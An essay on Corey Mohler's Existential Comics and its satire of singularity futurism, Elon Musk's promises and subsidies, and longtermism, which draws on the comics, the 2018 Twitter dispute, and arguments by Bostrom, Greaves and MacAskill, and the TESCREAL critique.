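# Corey Mohler's satire of the singularity and Silicon Valley futurism in Existential Comics

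## Corey Mohler, the comic and the futurism it mocks

Existential Comics is a webcomic about philosophy that Corey Mohler, a software engineer in Portland, Oregon, has drawn since December 2013. Its tagline describes the subject as "the inevitable anguish of living a brief life in an absurd world" and adds that there are also jokes. Most strips put famous philosophers in a silly situation, such as a game of Monopoly or a bank robbery, and have them act according to their theories. Mohler also uses the comic and a busy social-media account to mock technology billionaires, enthusiasts for thinking machines, and adherents of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Many of their forecasts draw on the idea of the singularity, a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction.

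The website Critical-Theory introduced Mohler in 2014 as a 29-year-old who had majored in mathematics, normally worked in software and had taught himself philosophy. He had planned a mostly serious comic with a few jokes, but jokes were easier and more fun to make, so it became mostly jokes. In the American Philosophical Association (APA) Blog's December 2016 interview, *Existential Comics*, he described himself as a "philosophy popularizer". He reasoned that someone who thinks philosophy is useless probably won't read an article about it, but might try a comic. He also called his knowledge of most subjects "pretty shallow", though good enough for writing jokes.

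The audience grew quickly. In 2014 Mohler told Critical-Theory that the site had around 100,000 unique visitors a week. One strip, "The Germans Play Monopoly", had earlier brought almost a million in one day and crashed the server. In April 2015 he told Becca Rothfeld, in *A Webcomic for Your Existential Angst*, that more than five million people had visited since the launch. The APA Blog counted 161 comics and well over a million views a month in December 2016. The Panpsycast (2018), a philosophy podcast, gave the same monthly figure almost two years later in nearly the same words, so it may have repeated the old number. None of these figures is recent, but the comic still appears in print. Philosophy Now, a magazine for general readers, ran a Mohler strip about Kant in its June/July 2026 issue.

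Readers also help fund the comic. At the time of an undated interview, Parka Blogs' *IMFA #8*, Mohler had more than 440 monthly donors on Patreon and earned slightly more from them than from advertising. In the tenth-anniversary strip of Existential Comics, he thanks those donors and says he would probably have quit without them.

### How a strip works, and whose opinion it carries

A typical page has panels with the philosophers' dialogue and a caption, an extra joke in Mohler's own voice that often appears when the reader hovers over the image. Under many strips, Mohler adds a short essay explaining who the philosophers are and what the joke depends on. The site's title banner also has a line of text that changes from page to page.

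Existential Comics' *Silicon Valley Philosophy*, an early strip about the technology industry, shows the division of labour. Its caption pitches Ubermensch, a startup like the ride-hailing company Uber, except that a philosopher arrives within 15 minutes to argue about the nature of justice. The name is Nietzsche's word for a higher kind of human being. The caption then lists the five philosophers in the strip and concedes that, except for Nietzsche's, their lines have little to do with their philosophies.

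A line of dialogue may not represent the views of even the philosopher who speaks it, and it is weaker evidence still of Mohler's own. On the site's "about" page, Mohler warns that the characters in the serious comics do not represent his views "per se". He says this only of the serious comics, but the joke strips call for at least as much caution. In *Philosophical Discussion Group* (comic 376, probably from about the start of 2021), for example, Karl Marx answers every ethical puzzle by proposing a communist revolution. When the others object, he flips the table over, and someone points out that nothing has changed except that the table is upside down. Mohler could seem to be a revolutionary or a sceptic about revolutions, depending on whether the reader took Marx or the objector to speak for him.

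Captions, notes, social posts and interviews are therefore better evidence of Mohler's opinions than dialogue, which mainly shows what he found funny. Even these sources need some care, since a caption is still a joke, and Mohler says on the "about" page that on many philosophical issues he tends to sympathize with whatever he read last.

### Existentialism and socialism

Two commitments appear consistently in that better evidence. One is existentialism, the tradition of Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, which holds that people have no fixed nature or purpose and must decide for themselves what to become. In 2014 Mohler named Sartre as his greatest influence, saying that the most important philosophy concerns how to live and that Sartre understood this best. By 2016 his favourite was "probably" Beauvoir. He told the APA Blog that she was the only French existentialist bold enough to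 say what people should do.

The "about" page recommends Simone de Beauvoir's *The Ethics of Ambiguity* as an existentialist framework for ethics. The note to the comic *Dungeons & Dragons & Philosophers* explains the book's starting point, which is that every situation is ambiguous and a person has to act in it anyway, which produces anxiety. The "about" page also rejects the label "nihilist", rather rudely, but grants that there is a fairly strong case for moral anti-realism, roughly the view that no moral facts exist independently of us.

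Mohler's fullest account of Beauvoir is in the note under *Terminator*, a long Existential Comics strip subtitled "The Simone de Beauvoir Chronicles". The note begins with Dostoyevsky's arrest in 1849 and mock execution, then turns to *Notes from the Underground*, his first major work after his release from hard labour. The novel's narrator refuses to see a doctor out of spite, though he knows he hurts only himself. As Mohler reads the novel, even a complete and correct calculation of how to make everyone as happy as possible would fail, because people would reject it to keep room for their own wills. In Mohler's account, Beauvoir thinks spite is not enough. She holds that taking freedom seriously includes fighting for the freedom of others, and that a person who uses freedom to suppress other people acts in bad faith.

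A passage in the same note bears directly on futurism. Mohler writes that Beauvoir believed people who absorb their will into some universal, utopian goal are fleeing their freedom, because they treat the goal as an end that nobody may question. She did not object to ambition in general, which Mohler shows by retelling the story of Pyrrhus, a conqueror who plans one conquest after another and says that in the end he will rest. His friend Cineas asks why he doesn't simply rest now. Cineas is traditionally seen as the wise one, but Beauvoir sides with Pyrrhus, because all ends are temporary and nothing would be worth doing if only the final state counted. An existentialist of this kind can therefore approve of rockets, but would object when the destination becomes an excuse for people not to judge what they do on the way.

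Mohler's other commitment is socialism. The banner on the page of comic 376 defines it as "workers controlling their own lives" and says that it is not a matter of taxing the rich or of welfare, and that it cannot be mixed with capitalism. Under that definition, the opponent is capital, meaning the people who own companies and wealth rather than those who work for them, and the dispute is at least as much about who makes decisions as about who gets paid. Mohler criticizes capitalism on social media often enough that the entertainment site Bored Panda filled a long page with his tweets on the subject.

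Mohler's views on software fit the same pattern. He works in the field and plainly likes computers, but he objects to who owns most software. He told the APA Blog that he draws the comic with free software, which users may inspect and alter, and that the site's code is public under a free licence. He added that corporations own and control most software, and that its users can neither understand nor change what it does, which is "probably not an ideal situation" as lives become more digital.

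### The singularity, from Good to Kurzweil

The oldest idea that Mohler mocks has respectable academic origins. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces the core argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. After building the first ultraintelligent machine, people would never need to invent anything else.

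Chalmers separates this from a second argument, about speed. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and that machines as capable as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers grants that physics rules out a literal infinity, but he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits. The two explosions are logically independent, and people who speak of "the singularity" may mean either one or, more vaguely, that technology is changing too fast to predict.

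The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to these ideas in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise it with his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Fortune's July summary (2026), the book predicted human-level artificial intelligence around 2029 and continued acceleration until people and computers essentially merge, around 2045. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Vinge, writing in 1993, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

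### Transhumanism and mind uploading

Kurzweil's merger is part of transhumanism, the wider view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Transhumanism does not depend on a singularity, since a transhumanist would also welcome a drug that slowed ageing, but the two ideas often appear together because very capable machines might develop the necessary technology.

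The boldest transhumanist proposal is mind uploading, which means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the person, or a copy, runs there. It builds on brain emulation, which Chalmers describes as simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. Emulation alone would produce a machine that acts like a human being, but the hope behind uploading is that a particular person will wake up in the computer. Chalmers asks whether an uploaded human could be conscious and whether the upload would be the same person. He presents uploading as one way for people to keep a place in a world of far more intelligent machines. Mohler has also written notes on machine minds, and in one, to Existential Comics' *Intelligent Life of Earth*, he asks how much people think like chatbots.

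### What the company leaders promise

Good was a statistician and Vinge was a novelist, but the people who now make the largest forecasts run companies that sell the technology, which changes the character of the forecasts. Tech-utopian futurism is the expectation that technology built by private companies will solve humanity's main problems. Its best-known current versions, from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, differ a good deal.

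In June 2025 Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He expects systems with novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027, and wildly abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. With those two things and good governance, he writes, people can in theory have anything else. He extends Good's loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, to include factories. People build the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, and those robots then run the mines, trucks and plants that make more robots, chips and data centres. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity.

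Altman expects all this to feel gentle. He predicts that people will still love their families and swim in lakes, wonders will become routine, and the singularity will happen "bit by bit". Whole classes of jobs will go, but the world will grow rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. Some people will probably choose to "plug in" through brain-computer interfaces. He proposes first solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

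Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, is more specific and more wary of the genre. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed on tasks that may last weeks. His central prediction, quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is that such systems would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that a small number of very able researchers make these discoveries. Adding a great many able researchers might therefore raise the rate tenfold or more.

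The promised results include cures for most diseases, longer lives, treatments for mental illness and faster growth in poor countries, though Amodei says that distributing the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because experiments take time, data is limited and laws restrict what people can do. He also dislikes the "sci-fi" tone of talk about uploaded minds, and thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms.

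Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, shows less of this reserve. At the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, he said that AI and humanoid robots would make work optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually become irrelevant (Salon, 2025). He compared this future to the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, where abundance has done away with ordinary economies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts an 'Automated Future'* quotes him as saying that people might still work for pleasure, as they now play sports or video games. Musk also blocked Mohler on Twitter after a 2018 argument, according to *In May, A Portland Comic Creator Got In a Twitter Beef* (Middleton, 2018).

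The promise had grown by January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported Musk's forecast that everyone would have enough income to have whatever they want and, within five years, better medical care than anyone can get now. In September he told a Chinese state broadcaster to expect "universal high income" and a billion humanoid robots by the next decade at the latest. He said in the same interview that anyone who wants a castle will have robots to build it, as Fore (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*. Days later, after an AI summit at the White House, he called an age of abundance the most likely outcome but said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. That is hard to reconcile with work as a hobby, unless he meant that jobs would evolve into hobbies.

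Musk has also raised an existentialist question. At the Viva Technology conference in 2024, he wondered whether life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better than people (Fortune, 2026). He suggested that people might still have a role in giving meaning to the AI.

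## Elon Musk and the claim that visionary promises serve the owners

The argument that ended with Musk blocking Mohler was about who had paid for Tesla and SpaceX. It began in May 2018, when Mohler joked in a post that libertarians who worship Musk are funny because Musk is "basically the villain from 'Atlas Shrugged'", Ayn Rand's novel about heroic industrialists. Mohler said Musk made all his money from government subsidies and contracts, and wildly exaggerated production to push up share prices. Salon's *Why is Elon Musk so bad at Twitter?* (2018) reprinted most of what followed.

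Mohler had not tagged Musk, who had almost 22 million followers to the comic's 205,000, but Musk replied during the launch of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket. He wrote that the big car companies had much better access to incentives than Tesla did, and that Tesla's market value had risen while incentives for electric cars declined. Mohler replied that the government had put far more money into Tesla and SpaceX than Musk had, yet held no voting shares. He linked to a Los Angeles Times article that put government support for Musk's companies at $4.9 billion. Musk called the article propaganda meant to distract from a much larger estimate of fossil-fuel subsidies. He added that even if the figure was right, the two companies were worth $80 billion, and asked where the other $75 billion had come from.

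That question rests on a mistake, and Mohler caught it. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects the profits that buyers expect, and can be many times what anyone has put in. By Mohler's count, Musk had invested about $70 million of his own and the government half a billion. Had the government taken shares for its money, he wrote, it would own part of the $80 billion. Musk wrote "No use arguing with chimp" and blocked him. (Middleton has the exchange ending on a different insult, the word "ass" followed by a top-hat emoji.)

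Mohler's position also changed. In the first post he said all of Musk's money came from subsidies and contracts, but in his next reply he called subsidies "a drop in the bucket" and complained that the public had invested without getting a vote. The later complaint is better and closer to his idea of socialism, which is about control.

Mohler told Salon that the argument and his recap of it had been seen 1.5 million times and had brought him 5,000 followers. He was a little disappointed that he hadn't had better jokes ready. He also drew a strip about the incident, "Elon Musk: Greatest Man Alive", which was online by late June. He told Middleton that Musk was "addicted to his cult of personality". Musk was also arguing with other critics that month. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk Suggests Big Oil Is Behind Critical Media Coverage of Tesla* (2018), he suggested that journalists might be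 hard on Tesla because oil and car companies buy so much advertising.

### Which Rand character?

The joke depends on a distinction in *Atlas Shrugged* between businessmen who produce things and businessmen who rely on political connections, which readers who know Rand only as a defender of the rich may miss. Hank Rearden develops a new metal and wants to be left alone to sell it. Orren Boyle, another steel magnate, uses his friends in government to get Rearden's metal nationalized. James Taggart peddles influence in Washington while his sister runs the family railroad. Rand calls the system in which Boyle and Taggart do well the "aristocracy of pull". Her heroes, led by John Galt, go on strike and let their companies decay.

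So Mohler was telling Musk's libertarian fans that they had misread their own book. His point does not require agreeing with Rand, and he plainly does not think that she was right. In his note to Existential Comics' *Marxist Business Consulting*, he explains that Rand's "producers" are the people who hire workers, not the workers who physically produce things. In his caption to Existential Comics' *An Ethical Dilemma Finally Resolved*, he concedes that the strip is unfair to Rand, because she would have paid Augustine a fair price for the bread before throwing it in the trash.

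Paul Crider came to the same conclusion about Musk years later in The Bulwark's *Elon Musk Thinks He’s an Ayn Rand Hero*, though he judges the novel more kindly. The podcaster Aaron Ross Powell describes Crider as a fairly progressive admirer of Rand who does not share her whole philosophy. Crider points to the billions in subsidies, SpaceX's defence contracts, and the more than a quarter of a billion dollars Musk spent helping to re-elect Donald Trump. He also reads Musk's remark, "Take away the subsidies, it will only help Tesla", as an admission that Musk would use the state to cripple competitors.

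That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Rearden would also have wanted the subsidies gone, and Cranford (2025), in *No, Elon Musk didn't say billionaires are tired of 'subsidizing everyone else's'*, notes that Musk has opposed government subsidies before. A critic can reply that opposing them is easy once your own company has outgrown them. But Boyle covets a metal he could not invent and Taggart cannot run a railroad, whereas Musk's companies have built cars and rockets that competitors then tried to copy. The Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth, in *Elon Musk could have been a hero in an Ayn Rand novel*, cast him as one of Rand's heroes. He hardly meant it as a compliment, since he thinks that Musk and those heroes both fascinate teenage boys and that the fascination fades. Musk recommends the novel as a "counterpoint to communism", according to the newsletter essay *Who is John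 Galt?*.

### The argument behind the joke

Mohler's early start-up strip, "Silicon Valley Philosophy" (comic 86), makes fun of how founders pitch their ideas but doesn't address ownership. Two later strips, both probably from around mid-2018 judging by their numbers, come closer to the dispute with Musk. In "Philosophy Comedy Club, with Karl Marx" (comic 243), Marx does a stand-up routine in which every joke ends with "you might be bourgeoisie", meaning a member of the owning class. One of his signs is thinking that the credit for a new technology belongs to "the guy who hired people to make it". Although Marx speaks the line, it matches what Mohler writes in his own voice about Rand's producers.

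In the caption of Existential Comics' *Desert Island Economics* (comic 234), an entrepreneur asks what the others will do without brave entrepreneurs, and someone guesses that they will "probably receive the product of our labor in full". Marx attacked German socialists for promising workers the undiminished proceeds of their labour in his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* of 1875. He pointed out that any society has to hold back part of what it produces to replace worn-out tools, expand production, insure against accidents, and pay for schools and for people who cannot work. The caption works better as a claim about who should decide what is held back.

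Mohler's posts and strips together suggest an argument that he makes only in pieces. Workers produce the technology, with a good deal of public money. The owner then gets the credit through a story about a visionary founder. That credit attracts investors, justifies enormous pay and brings political influence, so the owner has a reason to keep the story going whether or not the promised future arrives.

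Mohler says outright that workers and taxpayers produce what owners take credit for, and that hype brings in investment. He told Salon that Musk was good at self-promotion and at pumping up share prices far beyond what his companies earned, which he called the most desired skill in Silicon Valley. His complaint in 2018 was about production figures, so extending it to Mars, to robots, or to pay and politics is the reader's inference, though it seems a natural one.

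Existential Comics' *Herbert Spencer Visits Pittsburgh* tells how the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie invited Spencer, the philosopher of "survival of the fittest", to see his ideas at work. In the comic's note, Mohler writes that the philosophy pleased Carnegie because it showed that men like him were "driving society forward" rather than oppressing anyone. Meanwhile, Carnegie's men worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week, with one holiday a year. Spencer hated Pittsburgh. Carnegie need not be lying in this account, and Musk need not be either. A man can sincerely believe a theory of progress that also justifies his position, and the belief probably serves him better if it is sincere.

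SpaceX is a fairly direct modern parallel. *Elon Musk's big Mars lie*, an article in the socialist paper Red Flag, cites a 2023 Reuters investigation that documented more than 600 injuries to SpaceX workers since 2014, including amputations and one death. Tom Moline, a former employee, told Reuters that the company used the mission of reaching Mars and saving humanity to justify casting aside whatever stood in the way. Moline was one employee, and the injury count does not show that the Mars story caused the injuries. Still, his testimony concerns how a promise about the far future changes what a company asks of its workers now, which is the mechanism at issue.

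### How much public money?

The figure in the 2018 exchange is out of date. The Washington Post's 2025 analysis found that Musk's companies had received at least $38 billion in government contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits over about two decades. That total can't support the claim that Musk made *all* his money this way, because Tesla's revenue in 2024 alone was about $98 billion, most of it from selling cars.

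The total also mixes payments that deserve different treatment. For example, *Hey Elon Musk I Want My Cut of Twitter* (2022), a Radio Free opinion piece hostile to Musk, lists a $2.89 billion NASA contract and a $653 million Air Force contract for SpaceX, which come to about $3.5 billion. It also lists about $1.8 billion in other items, made up of $497.5 million in grants to SolarCity, the solar company that Tesla later bought, $750 million that New York State put toward a SolarCity plant, and $517 million of environmental credits that Tesla had sold to other carmakers. Tesla's rivals paid for the credits, but only because they needed them to comply with the law.

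Musk's defenders say that a contract is payment for a service, and they are mostly right about this. In 2014 NASA hired both SpaceX and Boeing to fly astronauts to the space station, and agreed to pay Boeing more. SpaceX flew its first crew in 2020 and Boeing in 2024. SpaceX had also learned to land and reuse the first stage of its Falcon 9, the most expensive part of the rocket, which let it charge less than its competitors. Taxpayers got cheaper launches, so it is strange to count their payments as charity to Musk.

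The comparison with Boeing is also a problem for the comedy-club joke. Boeing had public money and thousands of skilled engineers, and it still did worse. The way SpaceX organised the work made a difference, and the person who founded the company, chose its goals and hired its managers presumably deserves some of the credit. That does not make owning the company the valuable contribution. SpaceX's managers and engineers might have done as well under another owner, or as owners themselves, and comparing two firms is not enough to tell.

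Tesla's federal loan is the best case for Mohler's complaint about voting shares, although his opponents usually cite it for their side. The Energy Department lent the company $465 million, probably the "half a billion" that Mohler had in mind, and Tesla repaid it with interest in 2013, nine years early. The agreement also gave the government an option to buy about three million Tesla shares, which would have begun to take effect in 2018, but early repayment cancelled it. The public took a risk on a young car company and got back its money with interest, but no part of the later rise in the share price. A private investor who took that risk would have wanted more. But Tesla kept to terms that the government had agreed to, so the complaint is about the bargain that officials struck.

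### Promises and dates

Mohler's charge about exaggerated production was fair when he made it. In July 2017, Musk expected Tesla to make 20,000 Model 3s a month by that December. Tesla made about 2,400 in the whole fourth quarter. It reached roughly the promised rate at the end of June 2018, half a year late and a month after the argument.

His larger promises have done worse. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The company began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with a small number of cars and an employee in each to monitor the driving. Al Jazeera's *‘Hardcore’* (2022) cites a Time profile from mid-December 2021 in which Musk predicted colonising Mars within five years, with rockets eventually carrying 100 people at a time. That period ends in mid-December 2026, and as of early that month nobody had set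 foot on the planet.

Mohler's claim that the shares were overpriced has also turned out badly, at least as investment advice. Salon reported that many investors in the spring of 2018 thought Tesla was close to bankruptcy. Tesla delivered about 245,000 cars that year and about 1.8 million in 2023. Anyone who bought at the supposedly inflated price and waited would have done extremely well. Musk's dates are unreliable, but the promised products were often real, and shareholders seem to have learned to keep their shares without relying on his dates.

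### What the credit is worth

Investors have shown that they will pay for the story. SpaceX sold shares to the public on June 12, 2026, at $150 each. The price soon rose to about $185, which took Musk's estimated wealth to $1.4 trillion, according to Current Affairs' *A Trillion Dollars Isn’t Worth It*. This left-wing magazine despises Musk, but it also cites praise for him. A Fox News piece held that he had "earned every penny", and National Review gave him three cheers. The magazine also points out that his fortune consists mostly of shares in SpaceX and Tesla, and that a key part of the sales pitch for SpaceX is making humanity a "multiplanetary species". It is unclear how much of the share price depends on Mars, because SpaceX already has a large business in launches and satellite internet, and a buyer might want the shares for that alone.

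The link between the vision and Musk's pay is easier to document, because he made it himself. In an email that came out in *Tornetta v. Musk*, a shareholder's lawsuit over his Tesla pay, he cited colonising Mars to protect humanity against threats to its survival as a reason for the package's structure. The forum post *Musk's Questionable Existential Risk Rhetoric* finds the email's reasoning jarring.

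Tesla's shareholders later approved a much larger award in November 2025, worth up to about $1 trillion in shares over ten years. To collect all of it, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet operating targets, which include delivering 20 million vehicles and a million humanoid robots and putting a million robotaxis into service. Each instalment requires a business result as well as a higher market value, so Musk can't collect on promises alone, though promises can raise the market value. He promises that the robots will make work optional, and delivering them is also one of the targets he is paid for meeting.

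Musk's political influence is real, but it is harder to trace to his visionary story in particular. He could spend a quarter of a billion dollars on an election because he was very rich, and an heir with no vision could have done the same. *Muskian Futurism*, by Jamie Ranger and Will Ranger, describes his politics and futurism as part of a grouping of overlapping ideologies, in which personal self-interest is one strand alongside futurism, cyber-libertarianism, neo-reaction and white supremacism. On that view, the promises serve the owner but are not only a cover for his self-interest.

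### Who bore the risk

The usual defence of Musk's reward is that he took the risk. The economics textbook *No Free Lunch* makes the general argument that the entrepreneur bears all the risk and earns a profit only by serving customers well. Musk fits this description better than most rich men. He put much of his PayPal money into SpaceX and Tesla, which both seemed likely to fail. SpaceX's first three launches did fail, and by the end of 2008 both companies had almost run out of cash. Even Sam Dogen, the finance writer whom Bored Panda interviewed for its page of Mohler's tweets, was willing to make an exception for founders when he called the pay of some hired chief executives "egregious and embarrassing".

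The textbook's claim is weakest in the word "all." The Energy Department would have lost money if Tesla had gone under in 2011, Tesla's employees would have lost their jobs, and some of SpaceX's workers lost fingers. Musk's early risk justifies a large reward, but it does not determine how large the reward should be or explain why the others who took risks should have no say in the companies. VICE News reported that Musk called himself a socialist a few weeks after blocking Mohler, while maintaining that corporations should provide for most of society's needs and that his Tesla factory should not unionize.

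## Longtermism and the claim that the far future distracts from the present

When Musk defended his Tesla pay by citing threats to human survival, he was borrowing an argument that longtermists had worked out in far more detail. Mohler mocked them directly in "A Long Term Birthday Problem" (comic 485), probably from early 2023, a few months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the longtermists' best-known young donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. In the caption, Mohler calls it an "incredible coincidence" that effective altruists and longtermists are always rich white men living off the most exploited people. In his telling, these men have discovered that humanity will do best, now and for ever, if everything can "continue as is" while they donate "like 12% of their paychecks".

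Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many members pledge a tenth of their income, which is presumably where Mohler got his 12%. Plenty of them donate that money entirely to people alive now, so an effective altruist need not be a longtermist. "Always" is also wrong, because Hilary Greaves, who co-wrote the best-known academic defence of longtermism, is a woman.

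Mohler accuses longtermists of holding a belief that suits them and of doing nothing about present exploitation. Either accusation could be true without the other. For example, a banker who gives half her salary to pandemic research makes a real sacrifice but does nothing about how her bank makes its money. The Intercept (2022) had already accused Musk of self-interest, saying that helping people reach Mars works as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for anything else he does.

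### Ideology and the two-percent tax

*The Twilight Zone, with Slavoj Zizek* (Existential Comics 123, probably from early 2016) shows the reasoning behind "continue as is" more clearly. In the note, Mohler writes that Zizek, a contemporary Marxist philosopher, thinks capitalist ideology has spread so thoroughly through places like the United States that most people there can't conceive of an alternative. In the caption, somebody protests that he hasn't finished, because they have also raised the tax on the rich by two percent. Mohler's 12% joke also follows a grand promise with a small percentage.

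Ideology in this sense is not a lie. An effective altruist may compare a hundred causes quite honestly and never put the ownership of companies on the list. Mohler's "coincidence" is sarcastic, but it doesn't require anyone to be a cynic, any more than his account of Carnegie did. He never applies Zizek to longtermists himself, and he presents the note as an explanation of Zizek's ideas, not his own. (He tells Bernie Sanders fans who dislike the definition of socialism in it to email Zizek.)

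### The case for the far future

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the most important feature of what we do today is its impact on the far future, which they define as everything from roughly a century from now. They apply this claim to decisions about how a society or a person should spend money to do good, and which career to choose. They argue that in those decisions the best available benefits to the far future are many times larger than the best near-term ones, even after we exclude every option that does net harm in the near term.

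The argument depends on two premises, that there will be a very large number of future people and that we can affect them. People usually doubt the second because the effects of our actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions last. Extinction is permanent, and if humanity survives its present dangers, it may survive for a very long time, so an action that makes survival slightly more likely has lasting effects.

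Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* contains the best-known calculation of this kind. Suppose the galaxies people could reach will support life for a billion years. Waiting ten million years to settle them would lose 1% of that time, and so about 1% of the lives people might have lived there. Extinction would lose all of them. Lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point therefore saves, on average, 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years' worth of life. Bostrom concludes that someone who wants the greatest total happiness should care far more about whether humanity settles these galaxies than how soon.

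Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on human survival with spending on insecticide-treated bed nets, which on their 2020 figures save a life for about $4,000. They calculate the expected number of lives per $100 for three estimates of how many people are still to come. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future people. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes no chance of space settlement or conscious machines.

| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
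|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligent AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, bed nets are much more cost-effective than asteroid detection and slightly more cost-effective than pandemic work. Only AI safety is more cost-effective than bed nets on every estimate, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these figures imply that the spending would reduce the risk by one in 100,000. They concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for these numbers.

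Greaves and MacAskill also list "fanaticism" among the weakest points of their case. A fanatical theory lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh near-certain help for people now. At the rate they assume for AI, a $10,000 donation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion. They tentatively accept such gambles, partly because rejecting them also has strange consequences. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) examines the separate worry that we predict the distant effects of our actions so poorly that near-term effects should guide our choices.

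The calculation also treats creating a happy person as a benefit comparable to saving one, which many people don't believe. In *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, Thornley grants that extinction looks much less bad to someone who cares about making lives good but not about making more good lives. That person could still want to shape superintelligent AI, because a badly designed system might fill the future with miserable lives.

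Mohler has a more existentialist objection to people who are this sure of the goal. In his caption to "Utilitarian Dictator" (comic 325), a speaker proposes banning philosophers who disagree, since "we already have it figured out". Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view permits anything like that. In a footnote, they argue that the good long-run effects of the French Revolution would not justify the guillotine, since France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

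"Continue as is" is therefore an unfair description of the doctrine. Greaves and MacAskill expect that accepting it would change much of what society prioritises, and they think rich countries should do a lot more. But their proposals, from asteroid surveys to an investment fund for future generations, all rely on existing governments and donors. They do worry that a dictator could use superintelligent machines to hold power indefinitely. A socialist would ask why they don't also worry about the people who own the machines.

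### What a motive can show

Longtermism could be true even if it suits the rich perfectly. Whether pandemic research does more good than bed nets depends on pathogens, probabilities and the value of future lives, not on the wealth of the person making the comparison. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of its origin the genetic fallacy.

A motive matters more when outsiders have to take somebody's word. The 1% in the AI estimate is a judgement that nobody can check against a record of past AI catastrophes. If the people who make such judgements also gain by them, others have good reason to want a second opinion from someone who doesn't.

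Greaves and MacAskill share this sort of suspicion. In a footnote, they say it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence" if bed nets, which they chose for their near-term benefits, also turned out to be the best way to improve the far future. Mohler uses "incredible coincidence" in his caption to express the same doubt about a convergence between what is best for humanity and what is comfortable for the wealthy. A longtermist who accepts this reasoning from Greaves and MacAskill can hardly object when Mohler uses it, and has to argue about the facts instead.

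Bostrom's arithmetic implies that a small gain in safety is worth a delay of millions of years, which is awkward for anyone in a hurry to build superintelligent AI. But a good deal of the movement's future money may come from AI. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy. Donors who got rich from AI companies might happily fund AI safety research but be less keen on closing the companies.

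Coefficient Giving has dealt with part of this conflict. It now plans to give any shares it gets from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. That removes its own stake in those companies, but its donors can still own shares in them.

### The TESCREAL bundle

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made this accusation in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want humanity's descendants to spread through space in new forms, and rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning. Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle of ideas drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or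 less any mental task.

According to Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the bundle through transhumanism to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century and finds the same discriminatory attitudes in it today, including an obsession with IQ. The paper also points out that the communities overlap, share visions of both paradise and apocalypse, and have received tens of billions of dollars from billionaires.

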